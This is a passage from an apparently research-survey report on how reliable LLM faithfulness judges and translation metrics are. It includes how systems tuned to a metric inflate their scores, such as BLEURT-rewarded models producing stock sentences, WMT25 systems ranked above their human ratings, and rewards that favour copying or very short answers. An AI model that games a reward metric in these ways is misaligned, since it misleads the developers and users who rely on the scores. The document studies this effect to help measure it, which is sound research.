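This result makes label noise a less plausible explanation for the earlier methods' low scores, because a judge scored against the same labels can get well above 69%. It also suggests that o3-mini could recognise many of the errors but did not notice them without help. Some of the gain may instead come from the examples showing the judge how these particular annotators decide borderline cases.

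### Equal accuracy, different verdicts

Two judges with the same balanced accuracy can disagree about which claims are wrong. Godbole and Jia compared five judges on 14 sets of claims, most of them single sentences from model outputs. The two best, GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck, both averaged about 77% balanced accuracy. Of the claims that at least one of these two flagged as wrong, both flagged fewer than half in five of the 14 sets and fewer than 65% in nine.

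The overlap was smaller in sets where less than a quarter of the claims were unsupported, which can happen simply because unsupported claims are rarer. Suppose two judges each flag 70% of unsupported claims and 10% of supported ones, and make their mistakes independently. If half of the claims are unsupported, the overlap is 45%. If 5% are, it is only 15%, because most flags are false alarms and the two judges raise them mostly on different claims. The judges' error rates are the same in both cases, but a developer who studies a strong model's errors by reading the flagged claims will see a very different list depending on the judge.

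Judges also differ in which kind of mistake they make more often. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 53% of unsupported claims and passed 68% of supported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck flagged 67% and passed 53%. Balanced accuracy averages these two rates, so it doesn't show the difference: GPT-4 Turbo scored 60.8% and Bespoke-MiniCheck 60.0%.

Two judges with nearly the same accuracy can report very different error rates for the same system. On summaries of media interviews from TofuEval, human annotators found that 49% of one model's summaries contained an unsupported claim. The figure was 19% according to GPT-4 Turbo and 79% according to the RoBERTa version of MiniCheck. Their balanced accuracies on these data were 68.5% and 68.8%.

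The figures below show how this affects strong and weak models. Each is the percentage of claims in RAGTruth's question-answering set that the annotators or the judges considered unsupported.

| Model that wrote the answers | Human labels | GPT-4 Turbo | Bespoke-MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.9% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.6% | 21.0% | 26.2% |
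| Mistral 7B | 8.4% | 23.4% | 23.9% |

The judges were most accurate, in percentage points, on GPT-4. But if the human labels are right, at least four-fifths of the claims GPT-4 Turbo flagged in GPT-4's answers were false alarms, though the annotators may have missed some errors. Bespoke-MiniCheck ranked Llama 2 70B below Mistral 7B, even though the annotators had found less than half as many errors in Llama's answers.

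Godbole and Jia also counted how often a judge's scores showed a significant difference between two systems when the human labels showed none, or the reverse. This happened for 26% of pairs on average with GPT-4 Turbo and 20% with Bespoke-MiniCheck. Neither judge ever ranked a significantly worse system significantly higher. Godbole and Jia consider correlations between rankings unreliable here because each set covers at most six systems. Small groups of translation systems gave erratic results for the same reason.

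Some human labels can be used to correct a judge's estimates, but strong models make this difficult. One method measures the judge's error rates on one system's outputs, then adjusts its estimates for other systems. When Godbole and Jia calibrated Bespoke-MiniCheck this way on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the system with the fewest errors, the judge's average error on RAGTruth's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles rose from 4.5 points to 65.6. GPT-3.5 Turbo had made too few unsupported claims to measure the judge's error rates properly. Adjusting the cut-off score instead, so that the estimated rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human one, reduced the average error to 2.3 points.

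### Paraphrase and distant evidence

Some of the judges' mistakes depend on how much a claim copies from its source, and this pattern is likely to matter more for strong models. Godbole and Jia measured copying as the share of a claim's two-word sequences that also appear in its source. The judges often flagged supported claims when this share was low and often passed unsupported claims when it was high. In summaries and long answers with heavy copying, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims. A model that rewrites its sources well can therefore look less faithful than one that copies, and judges can miss a single wrong word in a copied sentence.

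Judges that read a document in pieces have trouble with claims that combine distant parts of it. To isolate this effect, Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck on both full documents and chunks of 500 tokens. For the longer documents in Wice, a set of claims from Wikipedia, the judge passed 84% of supported claims with the full text and 63% with chunks. When chunking separated words that a claim had brought together, it changed more than 10% of the verdicts from supported to unsupported on most of the datasets. Fewer than 5% changed in the other direction.

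Range restriction doesn't cause either bias, because the first depends on wording and the second appears when the same judge reads the same document differently. Label errors could contribute to the first if annotators also find paraphrased claims hard to check, but they can't explain the second.

### Unit tests for judges

Developers sometimes test a cheap judge by how closely it agrees with an expensive one, such as GPT-4. Muller and colleagues built the GroUSE benchmark partly to check whether such agreement is a sufficient test. The benchmark has 144 test cases, 16 for each of nine questions. Of each 16, seven have an answer that deserves top marks, and nine have an answer with a planted fault, such as a distorted fact, a wrong citation or a missing piece of information. A judge passes a case if its grade falls within the range set for that case.

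GPT-4 passed 95% of the tests, and human annotators passed 96%. The best open model without extra training, Llama 3 70B, passed 79%. But a judge's agreement with GPT-4 predicted its pass rate poorly. On completeness, Prometheus 2 8x7B, a judge trained from the general model Mixtral 8x7B, had a rank correlation of 0.62 with GPT-4, compared with 0.43 for Mixtral, yet it passed only 25% of the tests, compared with Mixtral's 61%. On faithfulness, it agreed with GPT-4 more closely than Mixtral did, but both passed 72%.

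A judge can rank answers much as GPT-4 does and still give a perfect answer and a subtly wrong one nearly the same grade. But Prometheus had trouble partly because its developers trained it to give grades from 1 to 5, while many of the tests require a yes or no, or a decision that a criterion doesn't apply.

People planted the faults in GroUSE, so GPT-4's near-human pass rate doesn't show that it would catch the errors a strong model makes on its own. The tests are better evidence about weaker judges, because the correct grade is known in advance and so neither range restriction nor disagreement among annotators can explain most of their failures.

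### Ranking models and judging single summaries

The 2025 WMT contest also tested language models as judges of summaries. In *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) had models summarise sets of product or restaurant reviews, often written in several languages. Human raters scored summaries by 17 models for faithfulness, coverage, naturalness and coherence, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The model judges then scored the same summaries using the same instructions.

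| Judge | Ranking the models | Faithfulness of single summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Command A | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 0.35 |

The left column shows pairwise accuracy over the models. The right column shows accuracy over pairs of summaries of the same reviews, with credit when the judge and the rater both call a tie. If the three possible outcomes are equally common, guessing gets about a third right, so 0.51 is better than chance but not by much.

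These models were fairly easy to rank because their average human scores ranged from 3.5 to 6.1 and weak models tended to be weak on every criterion. Mistral 7B, for example, came last for both faithfulness and naturalness. A judge that detected only awkward writing would have ranked the models quite well, much like the translation metric that is not given the source. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that something like this inflated the judges' results.

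GPT-4.1 also gave perfect scores on every criterion to almost all the summaries of between four and nine models. The raters gave even the best models an average of about 6 out of 7 for faithfulness, so they saw faults where the judge reported none. A judge that gives everything full marks can't separate strong models, however many summaries it scores. The rest of the disagreement is harder to interpret, because the raters read many of the reviews in machine translation, which adds noise to their scores, and many of the summaries were so good that they differed little.

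These judges are no longer the strongest available. In translation, the best judges of 2026 clearly beat the older metrics, and faithfulness judges have probably improved too. But the models they check have also improved, and results for GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 can't show whether the judges or the models have improved more. To find out, researchers would need to test current judges on current models' outputs, with new human labels.

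### Shared mistakes and self-preference

A faithfulness judge may miss errors that it would make itself, as in the example of the mistranslated nurses. General knowledge is one likely source of such errors. In an example from Bao and colleagues, a passage states that water has a smell, and its summary calls water odourless. A judge that relies on general knowledge rather than the passage would pass the summary. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so a judge from another company may miss the same errors.

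Self-preference is a judge's leniency towards its own outputs, and it may arise because the wording is what the judge would have chosen. It affects comparisons between models, whereas shared mistakes can hide errors in all of them.

Tamber and colleagues looked for self-preference by having three models use FaithJudge to judge their own and each other's responses. Each model had written 511, and the table shows how many the judges considered hallucinated.

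| Model that wrote the responses | Judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judged by o3-mini | Judged by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 31 | 52 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 29 | 64 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72 | 105 | 110 |

None of the three models ranked itself first. Gemini and o3-mini each put the other slightly ahead, and Llama put itself last. But Llama flagged 37% more of Gemini's responses than o3-mini did, and 47% more of o3-mini's. For Llama's own responses, the difference was only 5%. One would expect this if Llama judged its own responses leniently or missed some of its own mistakes, but only human labels could confirm it.

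Godbole and Jia's figures are also mixed. On RAGTruth's business descriptions, annotators found 3.5% of GPT-4's claims unsupported, against 2.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. GPT-4 Turbo was the only one of the five judges to reverse that order, with 1.5% for GPT-4 and 3.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On ExpertQA, however, it labelled 62% of GPT-4's claims unsupported, against the annotators' 27%. If GPT-4 Turbo is biased towards models in its own family, the bias is small enough for other errors to outweigh it.

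### Panels of judges

The usual remedy is a majority vote among judges from different developers. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

Tamber and colleagues tested a panel of o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. The last column below is a rough estimate of what the panel would have scored if its members' mistakes had been independent, assuming that each judge is as good at flagging unfaithful outputs as at passing faithful ones.

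| Test set | Best single judge | Panel of three | Panel with independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, business descriptions | 85.1% | 85.8% | 93% |
| RAGTruth, question answering | 85.4% | 83.8% | 93% |
| RAGTruth, summaries | 84.9% | 88.0% | 93% |
| FaithBench, including unclear cases | 77.6% | 79.1% | 86% |

The panel beat the best single judge on three of the four sets, by at most about three points, and fell well short of the estimate on all four. So the judges were often wrong about the same outputs. Some of these outputs may be mislabeled, which would make all three judges look wrong at once, so the judges probably share fewer real mistakes than the gap suggests.

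The choice of panel members also matters. On FaithBench's clear cases, o3-mini alone scored 84.0%, but a panel that added three weaker judges scored 80.2%. A mixed panel is most useful when its members are about equally good and tend to make different mistakes. It is also a sensible precaution against self-preference in a leaderboard, though Tamber and colleagues kept a single judge for theirs to save computing costs.

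Disagreement within a panel of judges can show people which outputs to check, but it can't reveal an error that every judge misses. FaithBench can't measure how common such errors are, because Bao and colleagues chose passages on which detectors disagreed. To estimate how many errors all the judges miss, people have to label a random sample of the outputs that all the judges passed.

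## What happens when translation systems are tuned to a metric

The tests described so far compare a metric's scores with human ratings of existing translations. Developers also use metrics to build translation systems, by choosing settings, outputs or training updates that raise the score. This changes the kind of translations that the metric is then used to score. If the metric doesn't penalize an error, tuning can make that error more common. A metric that used to agree well with human raters may then score systems too highly if developers used it to build them.

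### Three ways to build a system with a metric

Statistical translation systems, the standard before neural networks, scored each possible translation y with a weighted sum:

score(y) = λ₁h₁(y) + λ₂h₂(y) + … + λₖhₖ(y)

Each h measured one property, such as how natural the text was in the target language or how long it was, and each λ set the weight of that property. After 2003, developers usually chose the weights that gave the highest BLEU score on a set of sentences with reference translations. There were often only a dozen or so weights. Tuning them could bring translations to the length that BLEU rewards, but left little room to exploit BLEU's subtler weaknesses.

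A second approach leaves the system alone and chooses among its outputs. In the simplest form of reranking, the system generates several candidates and a quality estimation metric picks the one with the highest score. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding can use a metric that needs a reference, because it treats the other candidates as stand-ins for one. With n candidates, the score of candidate h is

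score(h) = Σ u(h, r) / (n − 1)

where the sum runs over the other candidates r, and u(h, r) is the metric's score for h with r as the reference. The winner is the candidate that most resembles the rest, as the metric measures resemblance.

Suppose a system translates the German sentence "Die Sitzung beginnt um 15 Uhr", which gives the time as 3 pm, in three ways:

- A: "The meeting starts at 3 pm"
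- B: "The session begins at 3 pm"
- C: "The meeting begins at 5 pm"

The table shows invented scores from two metrics. A wrong number barely changes the first metric's score but lowers the second's by a further 0.10.

| | Metric that hardly reacts to numbers | Metric that penalises wrong numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A compared with B | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| A compared with C | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| B compared with C | 0.92 | 0.82 |
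| Average for A | 0.905 | 0.855 |
| Average for B | 0.900 | 0.850 |
| Average for C | 0.925 | 0.825 |

Under the first metric, C scores highest because it shares "meeting" with A and "begins" with B, even though C has the wrong time and the other two have the right one. Under the second metric, A scores highest.

The third approach uses the metric as a reward in training. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the system writes several translations of the same text and the metric scores them. Each translation's advantage is

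advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes translations with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If three translations get rewards of 0.90, 0.84 and 0.81, their advantages are 1.3, −0.3 and −1.1, so only the first becomes more likely. Repeated training can lead a system to write things it never would have written before, whereas reranking can only select from what the system already writes.

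These methods are now common. Of the 36 teams that entered the 2025 WMT translation task, eleven told Kocmi and colleagues that they used MBR decoding, and nine separately mentioned quality estimation.

### How much of the gain is real

The simplest case is choosing the best of several candidates. Suppose that a candidate's metric score is M = Q + e, where Q is its true quality and e is an independent random error, and that both follow a bell curve. If r is the correlation between M and Q among the candidates, the average improvement over a random candidate satisfies

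gain in true quality = r² × gain in metric score

Part of the gain in metric score is luck, because the candidate with the highest score tends to be one that the metric overrated. Suppose the metric's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with quality and a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 10 candidates then scores 7.7 points above average but is only 3.8 points better. The best of 100 scores 12.5 points above average but is only 6.1 points better. Adding candidates improves the chosen translation but also widens the gap between its score and its quality.

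Agrawal and colleagues found that COMET's correlation with professional ratings was only 0.46 among translations of the same source, which would make about a fifth of the gain real. The true share could be higher, since noise in the ratings lowers the correlation, or lower, since one system's candidates probably differ less from each other than the different systems' translations in that study.

A second metric can check the gain, but only if it makes different mistakes. Let σ² be the variance of true quality, s² the variance of the first metric's errors, and c the covariance between the errors of the two metrics. If both metrics use the same scale, the second one shows this share of the first one's gain:

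(σ² + c) / (σ² + s²)

When the two metrics' errors are unrelated, c is 0 and the second metric shows the true gain. If r is again 0.7 and the errors are equal in size with a correlation of 0.5, the second metric shows 75% of the first metric's gain, although only 49% is real. Two metrics trained on the same human ratings are likely to share errors, so their agreement is weak evidence of a real improvement.

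In this model, selection always improves quality at least a little. Reinforcement learning has no such guarantee, because the metric's errors may be much larger on new kinds of output than on the translations researchers used to test it. A system can then keep raising its score while its translations get worse.

### Weaknesses that tuning exposed

Researchers have used this effect on purpose to find out what a metric overlooks. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used COMET to choose among sampled translations between English and German. They found that it was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names, much like the first metric in the example above. Training COMET on additional artificial data did not fully remove this weakness.

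COMET had done well in ordinary tests against human ratings, which is compatible with this result. If few translations in a test contain a wrong number, a metric that misses wrong numbers can still agree with the raters almost as well. MBR decoding chooses among many samples, which gives translations with such errors far more chances to be selected.

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023), Yan and colleagues trained translation systems with various metrics as the reward and found a more drastic failure. The systems trained on BLEURT, a neural metric that compares a translation with a reference, learned stock sentences that scored well whatever the source text was. A test on existing systems could not have revealed this, because no ordinary translation system would answer every input with the same sentence.

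These results concern particular versions of two older metrics, and developers can at least partly fix a known weakness. Optimising against a newer metric and then reading the highest-scoring outputs can still reveal errors that the metric's correlation with human ratings does not show.

### The 2025 automatic ranking

In 2025, WMT circulated an automatic ranking, AutoRank, before the human one. For most language pairs, it combined five scores. Two came from LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, which used a GEMBA prompt without a reference. The other three came from the trained metrics MetricX-24, XCOMET-XL and CometKiwi-XL. The organisers put the five scores on a common scale, averaged them, and rescaled the averages so that the best of N systems got 1 and the worst got N. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody had established that the other metrics were reliable, they used only chrF++, a variant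 of chrF.

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, came first in every human-rated language pair except English to Bhojpuri. Its lead was often large. For English to Russian, it scored 1.0 (lower is better), and the next best of the systems that people later rated scored 4.2.

The human raters disagreed with AutoRank and put Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group of machine systems for 14 of 16 language pairs. The table below compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with Shy-hunyuan-MT on seven language pairs in which AutoRank had put Shy-hunyuan-MT first. A range of ranks means the raters' scores did not clearly separate the systems in that range. The ranks include human translations.

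| English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human score | Gemini 2.5 Pro, human score | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 2 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 | 5–6 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 60.6 | 11–16 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers trained it by GRPO with two rewards, XCOMET-XXL and a GEMBA judge running on DeepSeek V3. AutoRank included similar metrics, the smaller XCOMET-XL and two GEMBA judges. Kocmi and colleagues write only that the discrepancy "may be due to" this training. They saw similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or reranking.

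Nobody has published human ratings of the same model without those rewards, so the size of the effect is unknown. Tuning also can't explain every disagreement between automatic and human rankings. AutoRank put Shy-hunyuan-MT first for Maasai too, where chrF++ was the only metric. Human raters put it sixth there, with a score of 4.8, but they gave even the human translation only 9.6.

### One lead, several measures

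*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* shows how much a system's position depended on the metric. Seven of the English to Czech systems scored as follows. MetricX-24 scores closer to zero are better.

| System | XCOMET-XL | MetricX-24 | GPT-4.1 as judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.574 | −6.2 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.639 | −5.5 | 89.4 | 87.1 |
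| DeepSeek V3 | 0.565 | −6.5 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| CommandA-WMT | 0.594 | −6.0 | 86.2 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.576 | −6.6 | 89.7 | 80.8 |
| GemTrans | 0.596 | −5.8 | 81.8 | 73.2 |
| Laniqo | 0.608 | −6.5 | 69.9 | 66.1 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 0.065 higher than Gemini on XCOMET-XL. Gemini's lead over Claude 4 was smaller on that metric, at 0.052, and was 9 points with human raters. Yet human raters placed Shy-hunyuan-MT slightly below Gemini, as did both LLM judges. CometKiwi-XL and MetricX-24 also ranked it first, although neither was used as a reward in its training. Some of its lead on the metrics reflected good translation, since human raters preferred its output to that of every other machine system except Gemini. But the three trained metrics probably also share errors, and they supplied three of the five scores in the average.

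Laniqo is the clearest case in the table. *Laniqo at WMT25 General Translation Task* (Guttmann, Rostek et al., 2025) describes a system that combined preference training on artificial data with quality-aware decoding, which uses metrics to choose among candidate translations. Of the 20 systems that people rated, Laniqo had the second-highest XCOMET-XL score, ahead of Gemini, but the raters placed it between 17th and 19th. GPT-4.1, used as a different kind of metric, scored it 21.6 points below Gemini, close to the raters' gap of 22.6.

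An LLM judge is not always the safer check. GPT-4.1 gave its own translations the second-highest score, but human raters ranked them between seventh and ninth. The Command A judge ranked the same translations first, so GPT-4.1's high score may reflect features of the text that both judges score highly rather than self-preference.

### Egyptian Arabic

The most extreme disagreement was in English to Egyptian Arabic, where Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first in the automatic evaluation but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100. Like many of the systems, it had probably written Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in writing across the Arab world. Kocmi and colleagues point out that quality estimation metrics would probably fail to detect this, because most of them receive no label for the target language. They can therefore give a high score to a good translation into the wrong variety.

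CometKiwi-XL, which has no such label, ranked the two kinds of system almost perfectly backwards. It gave all nine systems with human scores below 4 higher scores (0.588 to 0.658) than any of the six systems with human scores above 50 (0.532 to 0.573). The metric was probably trained on far more Standard Arabic than Egyptian.

Naming the language in the prompt only partly helped the LLM judges. GPT-4.1 gave most of the six better systems higher scores than the nine bad ones, but it still gave Shy-hunyuan-MT a score of 75.0.

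Tuning did not create this fault. AyaExpanse-8B, a general language model the organisers added for comparison, got 2.0 from the raters, and a public translation service got 1.7. But a reward that ignores the variety does nothing to discourage the fault and may even encourage it. Many Egyptians would understand the texts that scored 2 or 3, but they were in the wrong variety, which the raters treated as disqualifying.

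Metrics do penalize some other shortcuts. Kocmi and colleagues checked whether a system could score well on CometKiwi-XL by copying the source text instead of translating it. Pure copies scored 0.23 and human translations 0.55, and mixtures scored lower the more source text they contained. Because a metric can penalize one exploit and miss another, developers have to test for each exploit separately.

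### Real gains

Shy-hunyuan-MT was also a very good system. It was the best in 10 language pairs among systems in WMT's constrained class, which is for models with at most 20 billion parameters and published weights. On English to Czech, raters preferred it to the human translation and to DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters. In seven of the 16 language pairs, it placed first or second, including ties.

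A second human evaluation supports this. A translation researcher re-annotated nine Serbian translations of each of 40 English documents, eight by machines and one by a human translator. The researcher marked both errors and "rewards", passages that departed from the source's wording but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. Counting both, the best three versions came from Gemini, Shy-hunyuan-MT and the human translator. Of the fifteen translated segments without errors, Gemini wrote seven, Shy-hunyuan-MT five and the human three. One annotator and 40 documents are a small sample, but the result makes it hard to believe that Shy-hunyuan-MT had only learned to score well on metrics.

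Its strength may come as much from its base model and training data as from the rewards. An abstract in *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* gives more direct evidence that tuning can help. It describes Direct Quality Optimization, which trains a system on preferences between translations, using a quality estimation model in place of human judges. Human raters confirmed the improvement. Translations also improved in languages that the tuning had not covered, which would be surprising if the system had only learned the metric's quirks in particular languages.

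Tuning a translation system to a metric can both improve the system and inflate its score. The inflation matters most when people use the score to compare a tuned system with an untuned one, because only the tuned system's score is inflated.

### What WMT changed

The organisers had expected some of this. The preliminary ranking cites 2024 work by Kovacs and colleagues on artificially inflated scores, and the organisers combined several metrics to limit the problem. They included the LLM judges partly to reduce the bias towards systems that rerank their outputs with trained metrics, but some participants used the GEMBA judge directly as a reward. A published metric stops being a good check once developers optimise for it, and here they had done so before the contest.

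AutoRank also affected which systems people rated. The organisers could not afford human ratings for every submission, so for each language pair they first took the eight constrained systems with the best AutoRank, then added the best-ranked remaining systems until they had about 18. AutoRank remained the official result for the systems that people did not rate. A system tuned to the metrics could therefore take a place in the human evaluation from a better system that had not been tuned to them.

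For 2026 the organisers dropped the preliminary ranking, and Kocmi announced in March that they would also stop using metrics to choose which systems people rate. WMT (2026) planned for people to rate every main submission except broken systems and, if there were far too many entries, the worst of the unconstrained ones. The faster side-by-side rating method helps make this affordable, as does dynamic sampling, which gives weaker systems fewer and fewer ratings as the evaluation proceeds. The conference programme on the *WMT26* page gives the subtitle of the organisers' results report as "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

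Participants can't tune a system to ratings that don't exist yet, so the new procedure removes the most direct form of the problem. One drawback is that estimates for weak systems are less certain because they rest on fewer ratings. Zouhar and colleagues also found a very small but consistent bias in side-by-side rating when a stronger system's translation is on the same screen. Human raters are not always available, either. WMT could not obtain ratings for English to Korean in 2026 and was unsure whether it could for English to Japanese, the pair in which Shy-hunyuan-MT had fallen furthest among the major languages.

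Developers still use automatic judges to build their systems. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that prompts a language model to translate a text and then to translate it again and "make it better". Another prompt instructs a judge to pick the more accurate of two candidates and to ignore their order and length, two known sources of bias. Developers can write such instructions only for biases they already know about.

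XCOMET-XXL, one of Shy-hunyuan-MT's two rewards, has since fallen well behind other metrics. In the 2026 results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces, it averages 0.681 over the system and segment levels, below chrF at 0.746 and the best official LLM judge at 0.830. Some of this gap may be because developers had tuned their systems to XCOMET-XXL.

Tencent's developers now use their own LLM judge, TransRubric, as the main measure for Hy-MT3, and they want such a judge to guide development as well as measure progress. Their error analysis found that Hy-MT3 has 74% fewer outputs with omissions or additions than its predecessor. They also report scores from a GEMBA judge that runs on a different model, and Hy-MT3 ranks first on both among systems that answer without a reasoning step. The second judge is a useful check, but both are language models with similar instructions, so they may share errors. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash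 is one of the two models that produce TransRubric's scores. Among systems that reason before answering, it ranks first on TransRubric and fourth on the GEMBA judge.

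## What happens when models are tuned to a faithfulness score

Language model developers use faithfulness scores to reward a model in training, choose among candidate answers and decide which version to release, much as translation developers use metrics. An answer, unlike a translation, doesn't have to convey its whole source, so a faithfulness score is easier to raise without making the answer better.

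### Raising the score without improving the answer

Suppose a user asks what to do about a heater, and the source is a recall notice. According to the notice, the company is recalling the heater because its thermostat can start a fire, owners should unplug it, and they can claim a refund until 30 June. A model's answer covers these four points and adds that refunds take two weeks, which the notice doesn't mention. The table shows the share of supported claims after various changes.

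| Answer | Supported claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| Without the invented claim | 4 of 4 | 1.0 |
| Only "The company is recalling the heater" | 1 of 1 | 1.0 |
| Only "The heater has a safety problem" | 1 of 1 | 1.0 |
| The whole notice, copied out | all | 1.0 |
| "I can't answer that" | 0 of 0 | undefined |

A user would want the invented claim removed, but the two one-sentence answers score as well as the answer with that correction, even though neither tells the owner to unplug the heater. An all-or-nothing score would favour short answers even more, because every extra claim is another chance to fail. Copying the source does no harm when it is a short notice, but copying forty pages wouldn't answer the user's question. The score for declining to answer depends entirely on how the software handles an answer with no claims.

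### Copying

*Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) measured copying as the percentage of a summary's words that also occur in the source. On Gigaword, a set of news headlines, systems that copied more scored higher on three automatic faithfulness metrics. Copying does make summaries more faithful, so a higher score doesn't show whether a new method has achieved anything besides more copying.

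They therefore built a control. They sorted the training summaries into four groups by how much they copied, then trained the same model, BART, on each group without trying to improve faithfulness. Annotators then judged each model's summaries of 200 articles. Faithfulness rose from 71.8% for the model that copied least to 89.2% for the one that copied most. A method has made a real gain only if its summaries are more faithful than those of a control that copies as much. The last column below gives that control's faithfulness, estimated by drawing a straight line between the two nearest models.

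| System | Words copied | Judged faithful | Expected from copying alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Loss Truncation discards training examples that the model fits badly, and DAE trains only on words that a factuality metric marks as factual. Both beat ordinary training by three or four points, but neither beat the control. Ladhak and colleagues' selector takes the four control models' summaries of an article and picks the one that copies least among those a metric rates as faithful. It beat the control on both Gigaword and a dataset of how-to articles. The margin is small for a sample of 200 articles, but it came from human ratings, and the metric had first been adjusted on human labels.

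Faithful summaries don't have to copy much. When the choice among the four summaries was based on human judgments instead of the metric, 98% of the chosen summaries were faithful, and only 64% of their words were copied.

### Training on an entailment score

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used a faithfulness score directly as a reward. An NLI classifier estimated the probability P that the article entails the summary, and the reward for a summary was

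reward = (1 − α) × log P − α × log(π / π₀)

Here π is the probability the model being trained assigns to the summary, and π₀ is the probability the original model assigns to it. The second term penalises the model for drifting from the original, and α sets the weight of that penalty.

They trained on XSum, in which the opening sentence of each BBC article serves as the summary. That sentence often contains details that the rest of the article lacks, and human raters found only 24% of these summaries faithful. A model trained on them learns to invent details, so there was a lot of room for improvement. The results for the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, were:

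| | Before | Strong penalty (α = 0.2) | Weak penalty (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the classifier | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Faithful, according to people | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Covers the important points, according to people | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Words copied | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |

With the weak penalty, the human rating rose by 29 points, almost as much as the classifier's score. People also found that the shorter summaries covered the important points better.

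The classifier became a much worse detector, however. Before the summarization model was tuned, the classifier rejected 36% of its summaries and people rejected 73%, so the classifier caught at most half of the unfaithful ones. After tuning, the classifier rejected 5% and people rejected 43%, so it caught at most an eighth. These shares are rough because people rated a sample of only 100 summaries. We would expect this decline if tuning removes the errors that the classifier detects and leaves the rest. Most of the remaining errors were small additions such as names, numbers and job titles. One summary called a man named Kevin O'Malley the Irish Ambassador, though the article didn't give his job. Roit and colleagues suspect that the classifier accepted such details because it had learned them in its own training.

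The researchers also examined 60 summaries for which the classifier's verdict had changed during training. In 27, the model had dropped a detail. In 13, it had replaced a detail with something broader, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about two astronauts. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, left out much more and wrote summaries half as long as the reference.

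### What the older metrics respond to

Tuning a model to a metric can only encourage what the metric responds to. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six metrics on unfaithful summaries after either a person had corrected the error or GPT-4 had reworded the text without changing its facts. A good metric should score the corrected summary higher and the reworded one about the same. QuestEval's scores barely changed after corrections, while SummaC, UniEval and AlignScore were too sensitive to rewording. Some metrics' scores changed more after rewording than after a correction.

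Ramprasad and Wallace also trained a small classifier to predict the human labels from surface features such as word overlap. Every metric did worse on the summaries that this classifier got confidently wrong, which suggests that the metrics all rely partly on the same features. But summaries with wrong human labels would also tend to end up in that group, and they would lower every metric's result.

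When GPT-4o-mini was prompted as a judge, its scores changed in response to corrections but mostly not to rewording. Deliberate manipulation hardly affected them, though most of the other metrics were vulnerable to it. But when the source contradicted well-known facts, the judge preferred a true but unsupported summary to a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for ordinary sources. Used as a reward, such a judge would sometimes favour an answer that departs from its source.

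### Rewards in 2025 and 2026

Newer work mostly uses language models as judges and trains with GRPO, as in Shy-hunyuan-MT. Some of it checks claims against web pages instead of a supplied document, but the reward has the same form.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B using the share of an answer's claims that web searches supported as the reward. They then added other terms to the reward. They used GPT-4o to compare the answers with those of the original model.

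| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Share supported | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share and number supported | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share supported and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

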